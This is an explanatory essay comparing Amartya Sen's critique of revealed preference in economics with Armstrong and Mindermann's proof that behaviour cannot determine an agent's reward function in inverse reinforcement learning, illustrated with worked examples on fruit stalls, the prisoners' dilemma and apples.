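# Sen's critique of revealed preference and the limits of inferring rewards from behaviour

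## How economists and machines infer preferences from behaviour

Revealed preference is a method in economics that uses a person's choices to infer their preference ordering, which ranks options from better to worse. The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938, and it became part of standard consumer theory. Since 2000, computer science has had a similar family of methods, called inverse reinforcement learning, which take a record of what an agent did and look for a reward function, a numerical score that would explain those actions.

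Both methods of inferring preferences from behaviour face a basic objection. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in 1973 and 1977 that a person's choices reveal neither their preferences nor their welfare. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how it turns wants into action. The two objections sound alike, but how close they are depends on what economists and machines infer and on the assumptions they make.

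### Why Samuelson started from choices

The economists of the 1870s and 1880s explained a purchase by the pleasure it gave. *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands, 2007) gives the example of a consumer who gets 20 units of utility from one bundle of goods and 25 from another, where the units measure a feeling. By the early twentieth century, introspection no longer counted as scientific observation, and a theory based on felt pleasure had become hard to defend. A first response was the "ordinal" view, which Vilfredo Pareto began and John Hicks and Roy Allen worked out in 1934. It kept the ranking and dropped the amounts, so a utility function records only that the consumer ranks the second bundle above the first. Utilities of 3 and 1,000 would express the same ranking as 20 and 25, and so mean the same thing.

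Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, thought that the reformers had stopped halfway. If nobody can know by introspection how utility behaves, nobody can know the shape of an indifference curve (the line joining bundles that a consumer likes equally well) that way either. Economists justified the shapes they drew mainly by the plausible market demand that followed from them, which made their explanation of demand circular. In his 1938 article, Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed starting instead with the prices, budgets and purchases that an outsider can record. In 1948 he returned to the idea and used it to reconstruct indifference curves from purchases.

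In 1949, the British economist Ian Little considered the new formulation scientifically more respectable because, if someone's behaviour is consistent, it can be explained "without reference to anything other than behavior". Martins (2007), in *Neuroeconomics, Rationality and Preference Formation*, takes the quotation from Sen, who used it as an example of the view he was attacking.

How far Samuelson himself held that view is open to dispute. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues from the early papers and the dissertation that Samuelson advocated ordinal utility from about mid-1938, and that it is misleading to picture him as a young man determined to rid economics of utility. By 1950 he was certainly describing the weak axiom, his central condition on choices, as a step towards "new foundations for utility theory". According to Vienneau (2009), the historian of economics Stanley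 Wong saw this as a defeat, because a programme for doing without utility had ended in a theory equivalent to utility, though Samuelson called it a completion. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, finds several theories under the name "revealed preference", so no single doctrine can be attributed to Samuelson.

The quarrel leaves "preference" with two meanings. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, describes revealed preference theory as starting from choice and treating the preference ordering as a formal representation of it. But Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, say its main principle is that choices provide information about a consumer's *underlying* preferences. Inferring preferences from choices can go wrong only in the second sense, where preferences lie behind the choices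 rather than just representing them.

### The weak axiom at the fruit stall

The weak axiom of revealed preference is a condition on pairs of choices. If a shopper buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y, she reveals a preference for x over y. The axiom then rules out her buying y on another occasion when she could have afforded x.

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears. On her first trip she has 6 to spend, an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2. She buys 4 apples and 1 pear. She could have bought 2 of each for the same money, so she has revealed a preference for 4 apples and 1 pear over 2 of each.

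| Trip | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Budget | Cost of 4 apples, 1 pear | Cost of 2 apples, 2 pears | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 and 1 |
| Next, version A | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 2 and 2 |
| Next, version B | 1 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2 and 2 |

In version A, she switches to 2 and 2, which is consistent with the axiom because her old bundle now costs 9 and she has only 6. In version B, she makes the same switch, but her old bundle costs 7 and she has 8. This violates the axiom, because she earlier chose the old bundle over 2 and 2, and now she chooses 2 and 2 even though the old bundle is cheaper.

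One utility function that fits version A is the square of the number of apples, multiplied by the number of pears. The first bundle scores 16 and the second 8, and on each trip the shopper bought the bundle with the highest score she could afford. Twice this score, or its cube, would fit equally well. No utility function fits version B, provided she would always like a little more of something.

With more than two goods, a shopper can satisfy the weak axiom in every pair of choices and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker introduced the strong axiom, which rules out such cycles of any length. Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the economist can see a consumer's entire demand function, meaning what she would buy at every combination of prices and budget. Sydney Afriat dropped this assumption in 1967. His theorem, as stated by Demuynck and Hjertstrand,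 is that for any finite list of prices and purchases, a slightly relaxed version of the strong axiom holds if and only if some utility function fits the whole list.

People can fail these tests, but a failure doesn't reveal its cause. The shopper in version B may have misread a price, or stopped liking apples since her first trip, and the receipts would be the same either way. Even judging her choices inconsistent may require more information than the receipts contain, as Sen (1993) later argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice*.

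### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In chess the reward is easy to specify: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But nobody knows how to specify the reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), which surveys the economic and machine-learning work together, gives this difficulty as the motive for inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced that method in 2000. It recovers a reward function from demonstrations by a person or an expert, then trains a machine on that function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two typical users, an engineer with recordings of expert helicopter pilots and a marketing analyst with a log of redeemed coupons who wants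 to predict the response to a new offer.

The standard set-up includes a set of situations (called "states" in the literature), a set of actions, and the probability that each action in one situation leads to another situation. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation. Economists use the word differently, for taxes and regulations. A *reward function* gives a numerical score to each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants.

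Armstrong and Mindermann add a third object, the *planner*, which most earlier work had left implicit. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, and it contains all the agent's rationality, biases and blind spots. In symbols, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. A planner and a reward function form a *compatible pair* if together they produce the observed policy.

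The fruit stall fits this scheme fairly easily. A situation is a set of prices and a budget, an action is a purchase, and the policy is the shopper's demand function. The reward function can be apples squared times pears. The planner is "buy the affordable bundle with the highest score", which Samuelson's method takes for granted. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict every action, much as Samuelson assumed that the demand function was fully visible, so any problem that remains isn't due to a shortage of data.

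### Two assumptions about the agent

To infer a reward function from a policy, an observer has to assume something about the planner, and two assumptions are most common. The first is that the agent is optimal, meaning that in every situation it takes the action with the highest value. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the expected later rewards, which usually count for somewhat less. The earliest algorithms looked for a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

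Real people don't behave like that, if only because the same person in what looks like the same situation does different things on different days. The second assumption makes room for this. A *noisily rational* agent (also "Boltzmann-rational") picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, the sum runs over all available actions b, and σ sets the amount of noise. If two options are worth 2 and 1, the agent picks the better one about 73% of the time when σ is 1, more than 99% of the time when σ is 0.2, and about 52% of the time when σ is 10.

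This lets an observer learn from lapses. If an agent choosing between two options picks one of them 73 times in a hundred, the formula implies a gap in value of about one σ, so frequencies reveal the strength of a preference as well as its direction. But the inference now assumes that lapses are random and become rarer the more value the agent would lose. People also repeat the same serious mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point to work by Owain Evans and colleagues in which repeated mistakes of this kind make the inference inaccurate. Under the formula, a regular mistake is indistinguishable from a preference.

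Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. Daniel McFadden used it for one-off choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it in 1987 to choices that unfold over time. In their models the agent always takes the best option, but her reward includes a private component that the economist can't see and treats as a random shock. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, her choices look exactly like those of the noisy agent to an observer. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) sets out this equivalence and notes that both fields need structural assumptions to infer reward from behaviour.

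Armstrong and Mindermann class noisy rationality as one specific suboptimal planner, so they treat the 27 occasions in 100 on which someone takes the lower-scoring option as errors. For McFadden and Rust, the person had reasons for those choices. The two accounts give the same probabilities for everything observable, but they differ on whether the person ever chose wrongly.

The second assumption is also at work in the training of chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to a prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers fit a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, to many such marks. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer z depend only on the difference between their scores:

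P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

This is the noisily rational rule with two options and σ set to 1. The data usually pool many annotators, so the noise covers disagreement between people as well as each person's inconsistency. If annotators choose y 73% of the time, the fitted reward gap is about 1, whether each annotator was slightly unsure or most firmly preferred y and the rest firmly preferred the alternative.

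### From choice to preference, and from preference to welfare

Economists and machine learning researchers both make two inferences that are easy to mistake for one. They first infer a person's preferences from her choices. If she took x when she could have had y, they conclude that she prefers x to y. They then infer her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, from those preferences. If she prefers x, they conclude that x is better for her.

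Samuelson's programme aimed at the second step from early on. According to Econlib's biographical entry, his goal was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. In version A of the fruit stall example, the shopper goes home with 2 apples and 2 pears, a bundle she could have bought on her first trip, when she chose another. The economist concludes that the new prices have made her worse off. Because the receipts show only what she bought, this conclusion requires the assumption that she picks what is good for her.

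Modern applied economists do the same on a larger scale. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated preferences in the Danish car market from how people own and trade cars under very high taxes on new ones, then simulated other tax rates. They found that lowering taxes on new cars and raising them on petrol would improve the welfare of most Danes, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide. The claim about welfare needs both steps, whereas predicting what people would buy needs only the first.

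In machine learning, the purpose determines whether an engineer needs only the first step, from behaviour to a reward function, or also the second, from that reward function to welfare. An engineer who wants a helicopter to fly as the experts fly it can stop after the first step, because it doesn't matter whether the manoeuvres were good for the pilots. Google Maps is a less clear case. Its engineers estimated a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Forecasting which road drivers will take requires only the first step, but advising them which road would suit them best begins to rely on the second. A machine that has to look after someone's interests, guided only by a reward function inferred from that person's behaviour, depends on the second step completely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning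 for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economics, a culture of inference that tries to understand the world, with reinforcement learning, a culture of control that tries to act in it. One consequence is that economists tend to take the step to welfare in a published calculation, where critics can find it, while an engineer may take it just by switching on the optimiser.

Sen disputed both steps. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs concern the first. Whether that makes him their forerunner depends on the sense of the word.

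One sense is influence, meaning that his argument reached them directly or through others. Economics and inverse reinforcement learning have certainly been in contact. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites Samuelson's papers of 1938 and 1948, and *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) discusses revealed preference theory as related work. However, both came out after Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, and both draw on the founders of revealed preference rather than on Sen, its critic. Armstrong and Mindermann's own review of related work covers the early algorithms, noisy rationality and attempts to model particular biases, and mentions neither Sen nor revealed preference. People can absorb an idea without citing its source, so this doesn't prove independence, but anyone claiming influence would need other evidence.

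The other sense is shared logic, which doesn't depend on who read whom. Sen's argument shares that logic if it has the same premises and conclusion when restated in terms of policies, planners and reward functions. It would meet that test if he shows that one complete record of choices fits several different sets of wants, but not if he shows only that economists often guess wrong about which wants produced the record.

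## Sen's case that choice reveals neither preference nor welfare

Sen made his case over twenty years, in a 1973 paper, a 1976 Oxford lecture published the next year, and a 1993 paper. In the 1970s he mainly criticized the practice of inferring a person's welfare from her choices. By 1993 he was arguing that no one can even call a set of choices consistent without knowing something about the chooser's aims.

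### One word for two orderings

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, started from an ambiguity in the word "preference". Economists use it for whatever ordering represents a person's choices, and also for what the person thinks would make her better off. Either use is harmless alone, but an economist who switches from the first to the second has unknowingly inferred welfare from choice.

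Consistent choices don't show whether a person benefits from what he chooses. Suppose a man gives a tenth of his income to famine relief every year, whatever happens to his salary or prices. His choices can pass every test of consistency, and an economist can write down an ordering that represents them. The ordering would be the same whether giving made him happy or he resented every payment but thought he owed it.

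Sen also asked why anyone believed the consistency axioms. A consumer could face infinitely many combinations of prices and budgets, and economists have observed choices in only a tiny fraction of them, so their confidence in the weak axiom can't have come from observation. They find it plausible because they picture someone who likes x better than y and see that such a person wouldn't choose y when x is available. If that is right, economists never removed preference from their theory, because they relied on it to choose their axioms.

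His next example was Buridan's ass, which in the old philosophical story starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which to eat. An indifferent ass could have eaten either. Sen considered an ass that can't compare the haystacks at all. It would still do better to eat one than to starve, but an observer who saw it eat the left one would wrongly conclude that it ranked the left at least as high as the right.

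The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to how Sen uses the word "preference". In several papers and in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he argues that economists should keep a single notion of preference, a ranking that includes everything the person considers relevant, such as pleasure, duty and manners. On this view the donor prefers to give, all things considered. This usage is tidier than Sen's, but Hausman argues that preference still can't be inferred from choice alone, because choice also depends on belief. Romeo kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her. Hausman also agrees with Sen that what people prefer can differ from what is good for them. His definition widens that gap, since a ranking that includes duty and manners is a poorer guide to how well someone's life is going.

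### The prisoners' dilemma

Sen's main example in 1973 was the prisoners' dilemma. The police hold two partners in a crime in separate cells and offer each the same bargain. With the usual numbers, their sentences are:

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 2 years each | A gets 20 years, B goes free |
| **A confesses** | A goes free, B gets 20 years | 10 years each |

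Suppose each prisoner cares only about his own sentence. If B stays silent, A does better by confessing (freedom instead of 2 years). If B confesses, A again does better by confessing (10 years instead of 20). The same holds for B, so both confess and each serves 10 years.

Suppose each prisoner acts as if he cared only about the other's sentence. If B stays silent, A's silence cuts B's sentence from 20 years to 2. If B confesses, A's silence cuts it from 10 years to nothing. So A stays silent whatever B does, and B does likewise. Each serves 2 years, and by his real, selfish ranking each is better off than if both had acted on those rankings.

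An observer who infers A's preferences from this behaviour gets them wrong. A didn't confess when B stayed silent, so the observer concludes that A would rather spend two years in prison than walk free at B's expense. In fact A would much rather walk free, but he was following a code, perhaps one that he and B grew up with. Sen thought societies had good reason to teach such codes because people who follow them do better by their own preferences. Some prisoners do care more about their partner than about themselves, and the observer would be right about them, but they stay silent just as A does.

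The game theorist Ken Binmore answers examples of this kind by defining the payoffs in a game as revealed preferences. If both prisoners stay silent when each could have done better by confessing, then the numbers in the table weren't their payoffs, and they were playing a different game. This definition is coherent. But A serves two years in prison however his payoff is defined, so the definition answers Sen only if nobody goes on to treat payoffs as a measure of how well the prisoners fare.

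Sen thought economists had exaggerated the difficulties of learning about preferences through introspection and communication, and had played down the difficulties of interpreting behaviour. People learn about their own wants partly by thinking about them, and about other people's by talking to them. Summarising the argument four years later, he wrote that the revealed preference approach "presumes both too little and too much". It presumes too little because there is evidence about preference and welfare besides choice, and too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's welfare is only one. Talk is also fallible evidence, because people can misreport their motives. For example, a prisoner who kept silent because he was afraid of his partner has good reason to say he did it out of loyalty.

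### Sympathy, commitment and two apples

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, turned to the assumption that people act only out of self-interest. Francis Edgeworth had called it the first principle of economics in 1881, although he thought the people of his century were mostly "impure" egoists. Sen asked why the principle had lasted so long when even Edgeworth thought it false, and part of his answer was that economists had made it true by definition.

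If whatever you choose counts as what you prefer, and your utility is only a numerical record of those preferences, then you maximise your own utility whenever your choices are consistent. A single-minded egoist, a "raving altruist" and a class-conscious militant all maximise their own utility in what Sen called "this enchanted world of definitions". This seems to show that people are selfish only because "utility" also has an older meaning, a person's own satisfaction, which is not part of these definitions.

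Sen granted that the theory isn't empty, because it requires choices to be consistent, and observation could in principle show that they aren't. In practice this is hard to test. Someone who eats fish on Monday and steak on Tuesday isn't necessarily inconsistent, since she may like variety, and over a longer test her tastes may change. Sen expected a poll of economists to find that some thought the theory of rational behaviour unfalsifiable, some thought it falsifiable but so far unrefuted, and some thought it plainly false.

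Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people that the definitions hide. *Sympathy* is concern for others that affects your own welfare. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you ill, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy. *Commitment* is choosing an option that you expect to be worse for you than another you could have had. If the torture doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think it wrong and are ready to act to stop it, that is commitment. Sympathy fits easily into the standard theory, because a sympathetic person who helps others is still doing what is best for herself. Commitment, by definition, breaks the link between choice and welfare.

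Sen illustrated the difference with a story about two boys who find two apples, one large and one small. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large one. A is furious at the unfairness. B asks which apple A would have taken if he had gone first, and A says the smaller one, of course. B then asks why A is complaining, since he got the apple he would have chosen.

A strict revealed preference theorist has to accept B's reply, since on that theory A prefers the small apple if he would have chosen it, and he has it. But whether A has lost anything depends on why he would have chosen it. If his reason was sympathy, because B's enjoyment of the large apple would please him more than eating it himself, he has lost nothing. If his reason was commitment, because good manners require taking the small one, he has lost the apple he would have enjoyed more. His anger suggests commitment, which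 his choice alone could not show, because he would have chosen the small apple either way.

The story can be restated in terms of planners and reward functions. Suppose A takes the smaller apple whenever he chooses first. One pair that fits this behaviour has a reward function that assigns more reward to B's pleasure than to a bigger apple for A, and a planner that picks the option with the highest reward. Another has a reward function that depends only on the size of A's apple, and a planner that always leaves the larger one for the other person. Both pairs produce the same policy. Offering A more apples won't show which pair is correct as long as his sympathy and his manners would lead him to the same choice. Sen's own claim was less general. He was describing a single choice, and he thought A's complaint was good evidence about the motive behind it.

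The philosopher Philip Pettit doubts that commitment takes anyone outside rational choice theory. *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005) distinguishes two things Sen might mean. The first is that other people's aims can change a person's own, so that A comes to want B to have the large apple. Pettit thinks this is consistent with the theory. The second, which Sen came to argue in the 1980s, is that a person can act on other people's aims without adopting them. Pettit finds this baffling, because anyone who does something on purpose has some goal in doing it. If A leaves the large apple so that B can have it, A's goal is for B to have it.

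This seems hard to deny as a point about goals, but it bears much more on Sen's later, stronger claim than on his 1977 claim, which was about welfare. A can aim to leave B the large apple and still be worse off with the small one. A theory that counts every purpose as a preference can easily accommodate commitment, but for the same reason it can't be used to identify which of A's purposes are good for him.

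Elizabeth Anderson, also a philosopher, defends Sen in *Unstrapping the Straitjacket of "Preference"* (2001). She argues that what it is rational to do depends on whether a person deliberates as an individual or as a member of a group. A prisoner who asks "what should I do?" has a conclusive reason to confess. Prisoners who think of themselves as a pair ask "what should *we* do?", and silence is then the obvious answer, since it gives the pair 4 years in total and every alternative gives them 20. Each still wants a short sentence. Sen suggests something similar in the closing paragraphs of *Rational Fools*, where he says that many committed actions focus on groups between the self and everybody, such as class and community. If Anderson is right, committed behaviour can be rational, which Pettit wouldn't dispute, but an observer can't interpret a prisoner's silence without also knowing whether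 he was deliberating as an individual or as one of the pair, and the silence doesn't show which.

Sen's remedy in 1977 was to give each person more than one ranking. The standard theory uses a single ranking to describe what a person chooses, what is in her interest and what she thinks she ought to do, and Sen called someone who had no use for these distinctions a rational fool. John Harsanyi had already separated a person's ethical preferences from her subjective ones. Sen went further and proposed what *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes as a second-order ordering, a "ranking of rankings". A person might have one ranking of options by her narrow interests, another by her welfare including sympathy, and a third that she acts on. She can then rank these rankings morally. A meat eater who wishes he liked vegetables better places a ranking he doesn't have above the one he has. At best,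 his shopping reveals the ranking he acts on. It doesn't reveal the wish, because he could stop wishing and still buy the same food.

### The last apple on the tray

The arguments so far do not challenge the consistency tests. A committed person may pass them, and the dispute is over what that means. In 1993 Sen criticised the tests themselves.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell one of Sen's examples. A guest at a party is offered a tray with several pears and one apple. He takes a pear, but he would have taken an apple if there had been two. This violates the weak axiom. It also violates a weaker requirement called Chernoff's condition, under which someone who chooses x over y from a small menu shouldn't choose y over x just because the menu gets larger. Yet the guest's behaviour isn't odd, because he likes apples better but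 thinks it rude to take the last one. His choices are *menu-dependent*, meaning that his ranking of an apple and a pear changes with what else is on offer.

An observer who didn't know about the manners would have to call him irrational. Sen thought this showed that the idea of internal consistency of choice was "essentially confused". Two choices, unlike two statements, can't contradict each other by themselves. Taking a pear on one occasion and an apple on another is inconsistent only given some view of what the person was trying to achieve. Someone can also pass the consistency tests and still choose foolishly. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Sen imagined a person whose choices are flawlessly consistent but always the exact opposite of what would get him what he wants.

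The standard reply is to redescribe the options. The guest was first offered "the last apple" and then "an apple with another left". If the guest ranks an apple with another left above a pear, and a pear above the last apple, the inconsistency disappears. Sometimes this reply is obviously right. In 1957, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders fish rather than steak, learns that the kitchen also has frog's legs, and switches to steak. He believes that only good restaurants serve frog's legs, so he now expects a better steak. He is choosing between different prospects, because he cares about the quality of the steak, which the description "steak" leaves out.

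How much the reply achieves depends on how finely one redescribes the options. With the label "last apple", the theory still makes predictions. A guest who takes an apple from a tray with two apples and three pears should also take one from a tray with five apples and three pears, and if he takes a pear, his choice counts against the theory. But if the description of each option includes the whole tray, as in "an apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears", no option ever appears on two different menus. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that no pattern of choice can then violate any of the consistency conditions, so even a guest who picked fruit by rolling dice would satisfy them.

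So redescription has to stop somewhere, and the choices don't determine where. In the formal model of Bhattacharyya and colleagues, the economist has to specify from outside which menus count as alike for the chooser. She groups the trays with two and five apples together and sets the tray with one apple apart because she knows about manners. Bhattacharyya and colleagues build the most general version of the reply, and they still conclude that Sen is right on his main point, that nobody can judge whether a consistency condition is reasonable without looking at the chooser's motives.

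An economist might try to avoid this by using the coarsest labels that make the choices consistent, without asking about motives. That could work very well for predicting what guests will take, but it doesn't settle what they want, because more than one repair fits the same choices. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura proposed leaving the fruit as it is and changing the menu. Social norms forbid taking the last apple, so the economist removes it from the menu and treats the guest as choosing from what remains. On their account, the guest prefers apples to pears throughout, and a norm sometimes stops him from having one. On the redescribing account, he prefers a pear to the last apple and gets what he wants. The difference matters to anyone who wants to do the guest a kindness, since he would be glad to be handed the last apple on the first account and might well refuse it on the second.

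Bhattacharyya and colleagues criticise the Bossert–Suzumura version for assuming that people never break a norm. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may well take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear. An observer who saw him choose from enough trays could notice this and rule out a strict ban on taking the last fruit. That helps with people who sometimes give in to temptation, but the choices of a guest who never does still fit both readings.

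### Preference without psychology

A more radical reply is that Sen was arguing against something no careful economist believes. The neo-Samuelsonians, among them Binmore, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, hold that "preference" is only a summary of choices and never referred to a state of mind. They accept that people have motives, norms and inner conflicts, but say economists don't need to describe them, so Sen's examples, which are all about motives, don't undermine their theory.

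Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, thinks this partly succeeds. He argues that the modern theory escapes some of Sen's criticisms of the older one, but that the criticism still applies outside consumer choice and markets. The neo-Samuelsonian approach, he says, has particular difficulty with incomplete preferences, such as those of the ass that can't compare its haystacks, and with the different levels at which people act, as when prisoners think as a pair. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, examines three philosophical strategies for rehabilitating revealed preference and rejects them all.

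Hédoin's dividing line seems about right, and Sen drew a similar one himself. In 1977 he allowed that commitment plays a small part in most private shopping, apart from the occasional boycott, and a much larger one in paying for public goods and in how hard people work. A supermarket that wants to forecast sales of pears can safely treat preference as a summary of purchases. But the estimate that most Danes would gain from a change in car taxes is a claim about welfare. Gul and Pesendorfer are consistent here, since they take welfare, as economists use the word, to be defined by choice too. On that definition, the estimate means only that most Danes would choose the new taxes if offered the choice. It doesn't show whether their lives would go better, and the neo-Samuelsonians avoid Sen's critique by declining to answer that question.

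## Two proofs that behaviour does not determine values

Sen argued mostly from cases, such as the silent prisoner and the guest who leaves the last apple. General proofs came later, one from economics and one from machine learning. Both are very short, so most of the interest is in their assumptions.

### Any menu can be the best one to face

Kőszegi and Rabin argued in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) that economists cannot use people's choices to learn anything about which situations make them better off without adding assumptions that no choice can test. This would hold even if people never made mistakes and the data were unlimited. The proof is in their longer paper, *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), which cites Sen's 1993 paper on menu-dependent choice.

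In Kőszegi and Rabin's proof, h(x|X) is how happy a person is when she picks option x from menu X. She is rational if she always picks the option with the highest h on the menu in front of her. Economists have traditionally also assumed that h(x|X) stays the same whatever else is on the menu. Kőszegi and Rabin keep rationality but drop this second assumption. They prove that for any record of choices, and any menu Z in that record, some h makes every choice rational and makes Z the menu that leaves her happiest.

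Suppose we give the option a person chose on each menu a score of 1 and every other option 0. By these scores, all her choices are rational, and she gets 1 on every menu. Now suppose we add 10 to every option on menu Z. The option she chose there scores 11 and the rest score 10, so she still chooses it, but she is much happier facing Z than any other menu. We can't tell from her choices whether the 10 belongs there, because each choice is only between options on the same menu.

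Choices between menus can also fail to reveal what would make a person happiest. Kőszegi and Rabin show this with a deliberately absurd example. Suppose a woman's happiness is 10 if a painful early death is her only option, 5 if she eats cake when she could have died, and 0 if she dies when she could have had cake. She eats cake whenever she can. Offered a choice between a menu with only death on it and a menu with death and cake, she takes the second, because taking the first would mean dying when she could have had cake. She would be happiest with no alternative to death, but offering her the choice of menus gives her one. Adding menus of menus doesn't help, as long as she cares only about which outcomes she could have brought about and which one she did.

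Kőszegi and Rabin recommend common sense for this case and think the traditional assumptions are good enough for much of economics. But some realistic cases have the same structure. In experiments, most people would rather take $11 and let a stranger have $25 than have $10 each. They might mind getting less than the stranger, even though their choice suggests otherwise. They might be happier if someone simply gave them both $10, and choose the unequal split only because they would feel worse about costing the stranger $15.

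A formula in the 2008 paper shows how far apart behaviour and happiness can be:

h(z|Z) = f(z) − θ × (max g − g(z))

Here f(z) is how much she enjoys the outcome z, g is a standard she feels guilty about falling short of, max g is the best she could have done by that standard, and θ is the strength of the guilt. If θ is large enough, she always chooses the outcome with the highest g, so she feels no guilt and her happiness equals f. Since f and g can be any two functions, her behaviour can reveal g completely and f not at all. In Sen's terms she never acts from commitment, because guilt makes the dutiful option the best for her on that menu. So choices can fail to reveal welfare even when people always choose what is best for themselves.

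Kőszegi and Rabin also point out that nobody can observe whether a choice was a mistake. Even a perfect happiness meter would measure only how happy a person is with the option she took, not how happy she would have been with another option from the same menu. They don't think this matters much for policy, because policymakers with such a meter could compare menus directly. But it matters a lot to anyone who has only behaviour to go on and can't assume that people are rational.

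### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong published an early version of the machine-learning argument in an October 2017 blog post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. It describes an agent, H, that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing another until the outsider presses the switch again. Perhaps H wants to press the first button, and the switch works like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from social obligations. Or perhaps the switch changes which button H enjoys. H's program is the same in all three cases. One reader objected that a retractable pen also behaves differently after someone presses a button, yet nobody asks what the pen wants. That seems a fair objection to H as a model of a person, though Armstrong answered that many human values are also swayed by things that may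 or may not be relevant to them.

Without relying on H, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. Their one-line proof takes p to be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given. So even an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation can't rule out any reward function. They also prove that if a planner can produce the observed policy, some reward function makes it do so. They regard the result as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

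The planner in the proof looks like a cheat, because it ignores the reward. But other pairs fit too. Suppose a woman finds a large apple and a small one on a plate. When she is alone she takes the large one, and when she has company she takes the small one. At least five pairs produce this policy:

| Pair | Reward when alone (large, small) | Reward in company (large, small) | What the planner does | Best apple for her (alone, in company) |
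|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous planner, wants large apples | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher score alone, the lower in company | Large, large |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always takes the higher score | Large, small |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Ignores the scores and follows the policy | No difference |
| Greedy pair negated | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always takes the lower score | Small, large |
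| Courteous pair negated | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Takes the lower score alone, the higher in company | Small, small |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate, and anyone who knows a policy can write them down for it. Negating a pair means reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner treat each reward function as the original planner would treat its negative. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. The last row gives a strange account that fits everything the woman does, in which she hates large apples, does what she wants in company, and acts against her own wishes when alone.

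The final column matters for a machine designed to hand her the apple that would leave her better off. The machine could follow four possible instructions across the two situations, and each of the four pairs with a non-zero reward leads to a different one.

Watching her a hundred more times wouldn't help, because every pair predicts the same apple each time. A new situation can eliminate particular planners. If her companion falls asleep and she takes the large apple, that rules out a courteous planner that counts sleeping people as company. But a courteous planner that counts them as absent fits the new evidence with the same love of large apples, and the other four pairs can be extended just as easily. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, a 2026 paper that cites Armstrong and Mindermann, quantifies the difficulty. If two possible people would leave exactly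 the same record but want different things, any method of guessing from the record is wrong at least half the time about at least one of them.

### How much a wrong guess can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the cost of acting on the wrong reward function by *regret*, which is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the policy the machine follows, both judged by the true reward function. They take their bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied machines that receive false reward signals, such as a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. For any policy π,

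max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

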